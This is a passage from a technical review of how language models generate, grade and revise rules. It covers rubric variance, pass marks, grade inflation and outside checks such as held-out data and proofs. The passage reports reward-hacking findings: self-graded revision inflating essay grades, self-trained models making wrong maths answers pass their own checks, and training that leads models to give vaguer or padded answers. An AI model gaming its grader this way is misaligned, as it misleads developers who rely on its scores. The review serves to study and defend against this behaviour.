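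To measure how new rules affect scores, Gerek and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three separate rubrics for each of 100 software faults. A repair's score is the share of the criteria it meets, with important criteria counting for more. They compared how much scores varied between rubrics with how much they varied when GPT-5.4 graded repairs repeatedly against the same rubric.

| What the researchers repeated | Standard deviation | Variance |
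|---|---|---|
| Grading with the same rubric | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Writing a new rubric and grading with it | 0.081 | 0.0066 |

The second row includes variation from grading. Subtracting that leaves about 0.0062 for the rubrics, or 94% of the total. This is approximate because the square of an average standard deviation is not exactly the average variance, but the rubrics clearly add much more variation than the grading.

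Repeated grading would help more if each run used a different rubric. Averaging five gradings against one rubric would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.081 to about 0.079, while averaging one grading against each of five rubrics would reduce it to about 0.036.

New rubrics also changed which repairs scored higher. Gerek and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.96 between repeated gradings and 0.73 to 0.75 between rubrics. Ignoring ties, the order was the same for about 98% of pairs of repairs between repeated gradings and about 87% between rubrics.

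Yet the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating repairs that passed the project's tests from those that failed, with average AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84. A task has many reasonable requirements, and each rubric includes only some of them, so two rubrics can differ without either being wrong. Likewise, two runs could each produce 20 true rules about chemistry and have none in common.

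### Does a pass mark make the share of correct rules steadier?

For factual rules, then, a developer may care less about getting the same rules than about getting a similar share of correct ones. Suppose each run ends with n rules, and each rule independently has a chance p of being correct. The standard deviation of the share correct is:

Standard deviation = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to runs of 20 rules. The first two rows use the shares from the ULogic test, in which GPT-4 checked its own commonsense rules. The third row is for a hypothetical, much better grader.

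| Process | Chance that a rule is correct | Average number correct | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grading | 0.42 | 8.4 | 0.110 |
| GPT-4's own check | 0.51 | 10.2 | 0.112 |
| Much better grader | 0.90 | 18 | 0.067 |

GPT-4's check raises the average share of correct rules, p, but leaves the spread between runs near 0.11. The spread depends on p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it is hardest to predict whether a given rule will be correct. A grader that raises p from just below 0.5 to just above it therefore improves the rules, but the runs still vary about as much as before. Raising p to 0.9 cuts the spread to about 0.07.

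These figures assume that the generator replaces rejected rules until it has 20. If it starts with 20 and drops the rejects, GPT-4's check leaves about 16, and the spread rises to roughly 0.13. A grader that accepted 95% of correct rules and only 10% of false ones would leave about nine. By the precision formula, 87% of those would be correct, but with so few rules the spread would still be about 0.11.

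Rules from the same run may also be right or wrong together, for instance if the generator misunderstands the prompt. If the correctness of any two rules in a run has correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With n = 20 rules and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The standard deviation for the better grader then rises from 0.067 to 0.114, so its runs would vary as much as ungraded runs of independent rules.

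By contrast, a misconception adds nothing to the variation between runs if it appears in all of them, as when the generator always writes the false conductivity rule and the grader always passes it.

### Where repeated revision leads

Revision could reduce variation if it led different drafts towards the same text. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, tested whether a text stops changing when a model keeps rewriting it. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, without grades or a pass mark. The researchers measured each change as the edit distance (the number of single-character edits needed to turn one version into the next) divided by the length of the longer version.

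Most of the editing happened early. At temperature zero, the average change fell from 5.9% in the first rewrite to 0.03% in the last. At the default temperature, a simple curve fitted the average change in rewrite t, counting the first as zero:

Change ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

Part of the change shrinks by about 60% with each rewrite. The rest, mostly small adjustments to wording or punctuation, stays at about 0.7% however often the model revises.

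The experiment also adds evidence that temperature zero is not fully deterministic. At that setting, every abstract eventually went through a rewrite unchanged. A deterministic model would then have returned the same text in every later rewrite, but four of the 50 abstracts changed again in the last one.

A settled text can still be wrong. A text settles when the model finds nothing more to change, and a model with a misconception has no reason to change a false claim. Wu and colleagues also told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number, so an error in the original should have survived all ten rewrites. A Gemini model preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it compared, but it was judging clarity, style and faithfulness to the original. The conductivity rule is already short and clear, so it might settle at once.

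Even if every run settles on a final version, the runs may not agree with one another. Two drafts of a rule could settle on different versions, one true and one false. Wu and colleagues tracked how each abstract changed over time but did not measure how much the results of repeated runs from the same abstract differed.

The share of correct rules can also level off while individual rules keep changing. In the earlier example, revision approached a limit of 80% correct. At that limit, each further round would make four of every 80 correct rules false and correct four of the 20 false ones. The share would stay at 80% even though eight of every 100 rules had changed.

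#### Revising programs for materials

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs. Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.5 wrote programs to predict how rubber, brain tissue and pig skin respond to forces. In most versions of the experiment, the same model acted as a grader. It checked each program against nine physical requirements and returned it with reasons if it found a violation. The model that wrote the program then received data on the program's accuracy and revised the program twice. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of four datasets.

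They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the data. Revision did not have a consistent effect on the spread:

- On skin, the hardest material to predict, average accuracy rose with each revision and the spread fell slightly.
- On brain tissue, accuracy improved a little after the first revision and not after the second.
- On the two rubber datasets, Tacke and colleagues suggest that revision increased the spread, because the generator tried more unusual designs once it had a good program. But they also report no clear trend, since the spread was already large.

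Each round's results combine both models and all versions of the experiment, so the spread includes differences between set-ups as well as between runs. This makes the rubber results especially hard to interpret.

Selection had a clearer effect. Each run produced three programs, and the researchers kept the most accurate one. On rubber, nearly every run ended with an almost perfect program, even though the separate rounds varied widely. This worked because measured or simulated data showed which version was best. A grader that often ranks two versions wrongly could not make the results this consistent.

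### How to isolate the effect of a pass mark

Tacke and colleagues also ran their system without the grader, which comes closer than the other experiments here to testing a pass mark. Without it, Kimi's accuracy on skin averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.47, because a few runs went badly wrong. Adding the grader raised the average. But for Opus on one rubber dataset, a single poor run made the spread larger with the grader than without it. Each setup had ten runs, so one or two failures can determine the result of the comparison.

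The grader also raised the share of accepted programs that met all the physical requirements, from 47% to 60% for Kimi and from 90% to 95% for Opus. The formula above implies that, for 20 independent programs, the spread in that share would barely change for Kimi (0.112 to 0.110) but would fall from 0.067 to 0.049 for Opus.

But adding the grader changed several things at once. It filtered the programs, gave the generator reasons and caused extra rewrites. Many of those rewrites were unnecessary, since 97% of the programs that Opus rejected, among those the researchers tested, in fact met the requirements. None of the studies described here changed only the pass mark and measured the effect on variation between runs. An experiment that did so could work like this:

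1. Generate 50 sets of 20 rules from one prompt, keeping the model versions and settings fixed.
2. Copy every set into several conditions, one with no revision and the others with pass marks of, say, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95.
3. For each pass mark, add a control that sends back the same number of rules, chosen at random, with the grader's comments on them. This separates the effect of choosing which rules to revise from the effect of revising.
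4. For some sets, repeat the grading of the same rules, and repeat the revision from the same grades and reasons. This gives a separate variance for each source.
5. Have people label the final rules without knowing which condition they came from, then compare the standard deviation of the share correct across the 50 sets.

Every condition should end with 20 rules per set, since smaller sets vary more for that reason alone.

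A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about 24%, compared with about 10% for 50 runs. Ten runs per condition would usually be too few to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.11 from one of 0.07. Fifty would usually be enough, but would require labelling 1,000 rules per condition. The labellers should also record which rules make the same claim, because two runs can both be 90% correct and still produce entirely different rules.

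## Can a rule's grade rise while the rule stays false or says less?

An experiment like that needs people to label the final rules, because grades can rise without the rules improving. The grader may accept more of the false rules, or the rules may claim less than before.

How much harm a grader's errors do depends on how a developer uses the grades. Suppose half the rules in a finished set are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of correct rules and 30% of false ones. It then accepts 60% of the set, ten percentage points more than the share that is correct. This does little harm if the developer only wants to estimate that share, because anyone who knows the two acceptance rates can correct the estimate.

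Selecting rules by their grades favours the false rules that the grader misses. Training the generator on the grades goes further by teaching it to write more rules like the ones that passed. If its false rules start passing 90% of the time, the pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, but still only half the rules are correct. A developer who applied the old correction would conclude that every rule was correct.

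Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a score rises but what it should measure doesn't improve. It can happen in a revision loop without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times, with the same model writing and grading. Three people also scored each version, using the same criteria. GPT-3.5's grades for its revised essays rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. GPT-4's grades were also too high, but less so, and the human scores for its later versions rose too.

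The inflation seems to have come from the shared conversation. When GPT-3.5 graded each essay separately, without the earlier versions and feedback, its scores stayed close to human scores. The gap between model and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and grader saw different numbers of earlier rounds. A developer can therefore easily check for inflation by regrading the final rules in new conversations. However, the models tested are old, and essays have no correct score.

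### Training on the model's own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied self-graded training on school maths problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each training question and graded them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process once. The model had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low.

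On 1,319 test questions, the share of its own answers that the model passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The two error rates explain the gap. With p, t and f as in the precision formula:

Pass rate = pt + (1 − p)f

Gap = pass rate − p = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. In one of Zhou's three runs, t stayed at about 96% while f rose from 65% to 91%. With p near 0.2, that widens the gap from about 51 to 72 percentage points. Because f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − p.

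Training made the wrong answers themselves harder to reject. To check whether the model had instead become a more lenient grader, Zhou had the original, untrained model grade the answers to a sample of 128 questions, and its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter than before, but the arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap did not grow and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

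#### Where accuracy was high

The limit of 1 − p implies that a generator with few errors has little room for inflation. Zhou's results fit this:

| Model and task | Correct before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths without working | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B, maths without working | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
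| Qwen3 4B, maths with working | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not given |

A poor grader can still have a small gap when few answers are wrong, as in the third row, where it accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In the ULogic sample, 42% of the rules were valid, so the gap there could be as large as 58 points.

Inflation does not always occur. When Gemma 3 12B both wrote and graded the answers, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

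#### Agreement among three model families

Zhou next had Llama and Gemma models grade the Qwen model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three models accepted it. In the run described above, the three models accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. Across the three runs, the average after training was 65%.

Agreement among the graders had limited value for two reasons. First, each grader was poor on its own. After training, they accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so all three would have accepted 47% even if their errors had been unrelated. Second, their errors were related, which raised that share to 55%. Zhou attributes this to all three graders responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, a more plausible-looking answer is more likely to pass every grader, and no rule for combining their votes can prevent this.

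Training the Qwen model to satisfy all three graders raised the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model that was not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

### Committing to an answer first

Telling the grader to solve each problem itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, did not help much. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the grader to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, and counted a pass only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the grader could see the submitted answer throughout.

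This works because a wrong answer now passes only if the grader makes the same mistake. If the grader solves the problem independently, its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. A false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above that limit, so the answer the grader was shown must have influenced it when it was supposed to be solving the problem itself.

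The experiment's conditions favoured this remedy, because the generator had to answer without showing its working and was right about a fifth of the time, while the same model solved 93% of the problems when it acted as grader. Most self-grading loops don't give the grader such an advantage. On programming problems, committing to its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter grader but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong. When Zhou trained the generator on these stricter verdicts, the inflation disappeared but accuracy barely changed.

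#### What a grader could commit to for a rule

Code can grade an answer to a maths problem by checking whether it matches the one correct answer. Many different rules about a topic such as conductivity can be correct, and Zhou leaves outputs of this kind to future work.

The grader could write its own rule before seeing the generator's. If its rule mentions ions and the generator's does not, the difference may indicate an error. But a person or model then has to judge whether the two rules conflict, which brings back the problem of judging plausibility.

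It seems more promising to have the grader answer particular cases before it sees the rule. For the conductivity rule, it could answer whether water conducts electricity with table salt, sugar, ethanol or hydrogen chloride dissolved in it. The rule predicts "yes" for all four, so if the grader has already answered "no" for sugar and ethanol, code can reject the rule without asking the grader for its opinion of it. For a scoring criterion, the grader could first choose the better of two responses and then check whether the criterion favours the same one.

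The list of cases can expose a false rule only if it includes a counterexample. If a rule fails on 20% of the cases it covers, ten random cases will include a failure 89% of the time, but if it fails on 2%, they will include one only 18% of the time. The grader also needs to know the right answer for each case, and the rule's predictions must be worked out correctly. This version of the remedy is untested, but it would at least keep the rule's wording from influencing the grader's answers.

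### Choosing among several versions

Asking for many versions and keeping the one with the highest grade can also inflate grades, even without training on them. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and grade them. With one program per problem, the model accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the real tests. When it chose from all 16, it accepted about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed.

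Choosing well requires a grader that can rank versions of the same thing. In the test described earlier, with four responses to each prompt, Landesberg found that grades with an overall correlation of 0.47 captured only 21% of the possible gain. Most of the variation (74% for the grades and 81% for the reference scores) was between prompts, so it could not help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

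Ties make it even harder to choose the best response. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four get the same grade, picking one at random gives an average true score of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best response. In the actual test, at least two responses tied for the top grade on 99% of prompts.

GPT-5 could detect differences between the responses in some of these ties. When it compared pairs it had previously tied, it chose the better response 78.5% of the time. This helps explain why side-by-side comparison captured 61% of the gain when there were only two responses to choose from.

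The improvement did not extend to four responses. When the grader compared every pair among the four, the captured gain fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 80% is also far above the 21% in the main test, so the result must depend heavily on which responses and reference scores are used.

A better grader may matter more than the format. On 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible gain with ordinary scores, compared with 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. Landesberg estimates that capturing half of the gain requires a correlation of about 0.42 among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5.2's correlation was 0.70 and Llama's was 0.23.

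### Why a truth score rewards saying less

In the cases so far, grades rose because the grader made mistakes. A grader that never makes a mistake about truth can still give full marks to a worthless rule.

Weakening a rule can never make it less likely to be true, because the weaker rule is true whenever the original is and may be true in other cases too. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a vaguer claim as one that is true in more possible worlds than a precise one. Its method uses this by making a claim less specific when the model's repeated answers disagree. The method made a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions, by a measure that did not penalise vagueness.

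The conductivity rule shows what can result. Suppose that of 100 substances that dissolve in water, 60 are ionic and make the water conduct, 10 are not ionic but also make it conduct, and 30, like sugar, are not ionic and do not make it conduct. Each rule in the table follows from the one above it.

| Rule | Substances it says will conduct | Correct predictions | Conducting substances it identifies |
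|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever dissolves in water makes it conduct electricity | 100 | 70% | 70 of 70 |
| Any ionic compound that dissolves in water makes it conduct electricity | 60 | 100% | 60 of 70 |
| Some substances that dissolve in water make it conduct electricity | 0 | none made | 0 of 70 |
| A substance that dissolves in water may or may not make it conduct electricity | 0 | none made | 0 of 70 |

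The first rule is false and the other three are true. A perfect truth grader would give the last three the same grade, although the second is useful and the fourth gives no information. A grader unsure of the chemistry would give the fourth the highest grade, because no fact could make it false.

A high pass mark can force the generator to weaken a rule that is already true. Suppose successively weaker rules get grades of 0.60, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99, and the second rule is true. With a pass mark of 0.8, the loop can stop at the second rule. With a pass mark of 0.95, the generator has to weaken it further.

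A capable generator would probably not write anything as empty as the fourth rule, particularly if the prompt asks for useful rules, but smaller changes can cause much of the same problem. Adding "usually" or "under suitable conditions", or changing "makes" to "can make", protects a rule from counterexamples and leaves it sounding informative. A developer cannot just forbid weakening, because the loop should revise the first rule into the second, which is weaker.

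### Measurements of lost content

No study appears to have directly measured how much content self-graded rules lose in revision. The closest evidence comes from program specifications, which are rules about what a program must do. Software can prove that a program obeys its specification, but the proof does not show that the specification requires anything useful.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications for Java programs that had passed such a proof. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. The study tested whether each specification allowed correct outputs and rejected altered ones.

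Nearly 23% of the specifications placed no condition on the output. Another 18.9% allowed every correct output tested but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. Only 35.6% both allowed at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

One weak specification, for a program that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters, required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it would have allowed "a" to become "Q". *VerusEval* (2026) gives a similar example of a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the result to be as long as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9].

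These results show that proof software often accepts weak rules, not that revision made the rules weaker. Experiments that train models to be accurate come closer to showing a cause. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid errors by giving very short or uninformative answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five such training methods on the same model. The method with the highest share of supported claims in biographies raised that share from the untrained model's 35% to 37%, but reduced the average number of supported claims per biography from 12 to 0.4.

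#### Padding with safe statements

Rewarding the number of true claims as well can cause a different problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on the share of claims that were correct raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for more correct claims improved both the share and the number of correct claims but reduced the win rate to 36.9%. The model added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Rewarding accuracy and relevance together raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

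The size of those gains is uncertain. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the method with about a tenth of the training, the share of supported claims in biographies rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They did find the same kind of padding, and the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

A model could pad a set of rules about conductivity by adding "salt water contains salt." That rule is true, so it would raise the set's average grade without making the set more useful.

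### Scoring precision and coverage separately

Generated rules can also become narrower without becoming vague. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, had GPT-5.2 write rules, each a short piece of code, for predicting which company founders would succeed. One rule checked whether the founder had previously sold a company or listed one on the stock market. The researchers ran each rule on 4,500 founders, 9% of whom had succeeded.

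Each rule was measured by its lift, which is the success rate among the founders it matches divided by the overall success rate, and its coverage, which is the share of founders it matches. GPT-5.2 wrote 30 rules, received the results, and wrote 30 more.

| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average lift of statistically significant rules | 1.70 | 2.58 |
| Average coverage of those rules | 18.2% | 5.8% |
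| Precision of the combined prediction | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| Successful founders found | 21.0% | 16.3% |

The second round had clearly higher lift and precision, but its rules matched far fewer people, and the combined prediction missed more of the successful founders. The rule with the highest lift, 6.54, was about experience in computer security. It matched 0.38% of founders, below the researchers' own minimum of 1%. That is about 17 people, of whom about ten succeeded.

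This narrowing was partly intentional, because the second prompt asked for rules about groups that the first set had handled badly. It is unclear whether the second set was better overall. Mahesh and colleagues report that a combined score favouring precision fell from 27.7% to 25.0%, but the usual formula gives about 29.8% when applied to the precision and share of founders found that they report for the second round.

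Combining precision and coverage in one number can also let broad coverage make up for a false claim. The F1 score, for instance, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predictions that are correct and R is the share of relevant cases found. The true rule about ionic compounds scores 0.92. The false rule about everything that dissolves scores 0.82 because it covers all 70 conducting substances, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8.

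A safer approach is to set a minimum for truth, then choose the rule that says most among those that meet it. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) applies this to ordinary text, training a model to include as many facts as it can at a requested level of accuracy. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk of rewarding content alone. Models trained only to satisfy more of a rubric's criteria wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, these answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time. Rewarding necessity and factual correctness as well raised that share to 68.0%.

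Misu and colleagues tested whether coding agents write better specifications when they can revise them using separate scores for how well a specification allows correct outputs and how well it rejects wrong ones. The agents wrote specifications for 120 Java programs in each of two collections, with or without a tool that showed these scores. The final evaluation used different test cases from the tool's. With the tool, the share of programs for which OpenAI's Codex wrote a proven specification that did well on both measures rose from 60% to 75% in one collection and from 25% to 41% in the other. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the share rose from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, though the last increase could be due to chance.

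Stronger specifications were also harder to prove within the limit of ten tool calls. The share of Claude Code's specifications that passed the proof fell from 86% to 74% in the first collection and from 68% to 45% in the second. A developer who starts scoring content should expect a lower pass rate, even when more of the rules are worth keeping.

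## Which outside checks make the process more reliable?

The coding agents that wrote stronger specifications used a tool that ran each specification on test cases. The tool is an outside check because its results don't come from the agents' own judgement. This kind of check works only for rules that software can run, such as a detection rule for web traffic, and not for a statement about what people need.

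The table starts with the checks that establish least.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Rules it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Form and quotations | The rule can run, or its source contains the words it quotes | Rules in code, rules drawn from documents |
| Examples the generator saw | The rule fits those examples | Rules induced from examples |
| New data | The rule is right about a measured share of similar cases | Text patterns, detection rules, predictions |
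| Comparison with a known rule | The rule means the same as one known to be correct | Puzzles and exercises whose answer someone already has |
| Proof or model checking | The rule meets the stated requirements in a mathematical model | Rewrite rules, program specifications, rules that control a machine |

People can check any kind of rule, but slowly. Some general statements also allow a stronger check than they seem to. For example, code could test the rule that dissolved substances make water conduct electricity against a list of measured substances. The rule would fail if the list included sugar, which dissolves without making water conduct.

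### Form and quotations

Software can find some faults in a set of rules without running it on any cases. One such fault is an unreachable rule, which never applies because earlier rules cover all its cases. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) planted structural faults in rule sets of several sizes, and ordinary software found all of them. When models reviewed code and prompts containing 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule only two or three times out of ten.

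The same work describes a check on facts that a model reads from a document. The model has to quote its source, and software confirms that the quotation appears there word for word. A developer could require the same of rules drawn from a textbook or a regulation. This would catch an invented quotation, but not a rule based on a misreading of a real one.

Software can also give the generator better reasons for a rejection. Handschuh and colleagues sent the same faulty drafts back with two different messages. The model repaired the draft at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message named the fix.

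### Fit to the examples the model saw

If a rule is a piece of code, a developer can run it on the examples that the generator used to write it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, built a revision loop around this check. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several rules as Python functions, each from a random subset of the examples, and one more from the full set.
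2. An interpreter runs every function on all the examples, and the code keeps the most accurate one.
3. If its accuracy reaches a threshold, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, the model receives some of the cases the function got right and wrong, and rewrites it.
5. The new function replaces the old one only if it is more accurate on the examples.

The researchers tested this on models from 2024, with ten examples per task, one of which was deliberately wrong. In one set of tasks the rule transformed a list of numbers, and in another it was the Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. A task counted as solved only if the function was right on all ten new test cases. The table compares the loop with Self-Refine, in which the model writes its own feedback.

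| Model and task | Self-Refine | Best first draft, chosen by running the code | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lists | 39.6% | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 23% | 51% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 47.2% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Atbash | 19% | 48% | 52% |

Nearly all of the advantage over Self-Refine came from writing several drafts and using an interpreter to choose among them, which raised the share of solved tasks by 14 to 29 percentage points. Revising the chosen draft added another 1 to 4 points. A developer with limited time should therefore build the test that chooses among drafts before the revision loop.

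The threshold should allow for errors in the examples. If one example in ten is wrong, the true rule scores 90%, and a threshold of 100% would reject it and push the model to add an exception that fits the error.

Results on individual tasks also changed more than average accuracy did. DeepSeek-V3 solved 53 of 100 Atbash tasks when all the examples were right and 52 when one in ten was wrong, but 16 tasks went from solved to unsolved and 15 went the other way. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs, which the experiment did not measure separately.

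#### Why a perfect fit can mislead

A loop that tries many rules on few examples will often find one that fits by luck. Suppose a false rule gives the right answer in 60% of cases. It has an 8% chance of fitting five examples (0.6⁵). If the generator writes 15 such rules and their successes are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one fits all five. The code would then give that rule a perfect score and accept it.

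This is a concern in scientific work, where examples can be scarce. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, gave models five examples of a pattern in biology or chemistry, such as how a DNA sequence changes or what a reaction produces. In one condition, the model proposed five rules, scored them on the examples, refined the best one for up to three rounds, and then applied the final rule to a new case. The table gives average scores out of 100 over seven tasks.

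| Model | Answered directly | Stated a rule first | Stated, tested and refined a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 38.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5 | 26.0 | 31.6 |

Testing and refining rules scored higher than stating a single rule, but only by 0.4 points for Gemini. Compared with answering directly, it raised scores by at most one point and lowered Gemini's by almost five. One possible reason is luck with the examples. Another is that the models had to apply many of the rules themselves, because not all could run as code.

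Developers who test a generator on well-known rules can also overestimate how good it is at finding rules, because it may be recalling them from memory. GPT-4.1 scored 82% at working out the real table that links DNA to amino acids, which is in biology textbooks. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with an invented table, the score fell to 13%.

### Results on new data

Cases the generator has not seen give a fairer test. RuleChef, the system that writes text patterns to find personal details in court decisions, sets aside 20% of its labelled passages for this. When the model proposes a change, the code keeps it only if either the F1 score on those passages does not fall or precision improves.

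Kovács and colleagues added the components one at a time. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on separate test passages, for details with a regular format (dates, codes and quantities) and for details defined by meaning, such as people and places.

| Version | Regular format | Defined by meaning | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from one pass, no revision | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Revision, every change kept | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
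| Revision, changes tested on held-out passages | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| Same, with a model directing three rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| Same, with a model directing eight rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

For the regular formats, revision without the held-out test lowered the score by 11 points, and adding the test raised it by 20, so the whole improvement over the original rules came from the test. For details defined by meaning, most of the gain came from revision, and the test added six points. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs differ by about three points, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

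Held-out passages can't reveal a fault that none of them triggers. The pattern for quantities also matched case numbers, but it was right on both held-out passages it matched. Its category then scored only 5.7 on the test passages. A person who read the rules saw the problem and wrote one sentence of feedback. The repair took 92 seconds and raised the score to 35.6.

The same held-out set also becomes less useful each time the loop uses it to test a change. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking helpful, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such changes will pass. The final score should therefore come from a third set that the loop has never used.

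#### Replacing a guessed probability with a measured one

Many rules hold only some of the time, and code can measure how often by checking them against known cases. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-AR*, had DeepSeek-V3 write rules for predicting which company founders would succeed, each with an intuitive estimate of its probability. For each rule, code then found the founders in a sample of 1,000 training cases who met its conditions and calculated the share who had succeeded.

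The model received both numbers and revised its rules. Its instructions were to drop any success rule with a measured probability below 10%, the success rate among all founders in the data. If too few founders met a rule's conditions, the code reported "not enough samples" and the model was to treat the rule as unreliable. This safeguard matters because estimates from small samples are imprecise. If 5 of 12 matching founders succeeded, the measured probability is 42%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 19% to 68%.

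Repeated rounds of this process raised the precision of the predictions from 36% to 60%, while the share of successful founders identified fell from 14% to 9%. The measured probabilities only partly explain these changes, because each round also gave the model patterns mined from the data, and the researchers chose the best of several versions at the end. They also stretched the probabilities to separate strong rules from weak ones, so the numbers in the final system are no longer the measured values.

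#### Letting regression weigh the rules

A rule may be accurate and still add nothing to the rules a developer already has. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find how much each rule contributes to a prediction. For every text, a model judges whether a rule points to "yes" (z = 1), points to "no" (z = −1) or does not apply (z = 0). The regression then finds a weight w for each rule and a constant b that best predict the known answers:

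Probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …))

In one task, the system predicted which of two tweets people would share more. A rule about personal voice had a weight of 0.223, and a rule about clarity had a weight of 0.178. Leaving out the constant, the predicted probability that a tweet is shared more is 60% if both rules favour it, and 51% if the voice rule favours it but the clarity rule favours the other tweet. A weight of zero removed a plausible rule that urgent tweets spread further.

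The researchers also tried giving the rules to the model and letting it decide. The averages below come from DeepSeek-V3.2's results on six tasks.

| What made the final prediction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression | 73.5% |
| Model, given the rules | 70.8% |
| Model, given the rules and their weights | 68.6% |
| Model, given the rules, the weights and the regression's answer | 71.7% |

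Seeing the weights made the model slightly worse. The regression was also better calibrated than the model given only the rules, with an average calibration error of 0.17 compared with 0.40. Similarly, in LLM-AR, ordinary software that combined the rules reached 60% precision, while GPT-4o mini, given the same kind of rules, reached 46%.

A true rule can get a weight of zero if another true rule covers the same cases, because the regression may keep one and drop the other. The weights also depend on the model that classifies whether each rule applies, so a rule that this model often misapplies will get a low weight however good the rule is.

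### Comparison with a known rule

Grading is much easier when the grader has the correct rule, because it then only has to judge whether two statements mean the same thing. This takes no knowledge of the subject beyond the wording.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested such a grader with *Hero's Journey*, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one game, a guardian's class sets the size of the weapon that defeats it, and the guardian's role sets the colour. Models read accounts of past adventures and stated the rule. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, compared each statement with the true rule and scored it 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right or 2 for right.

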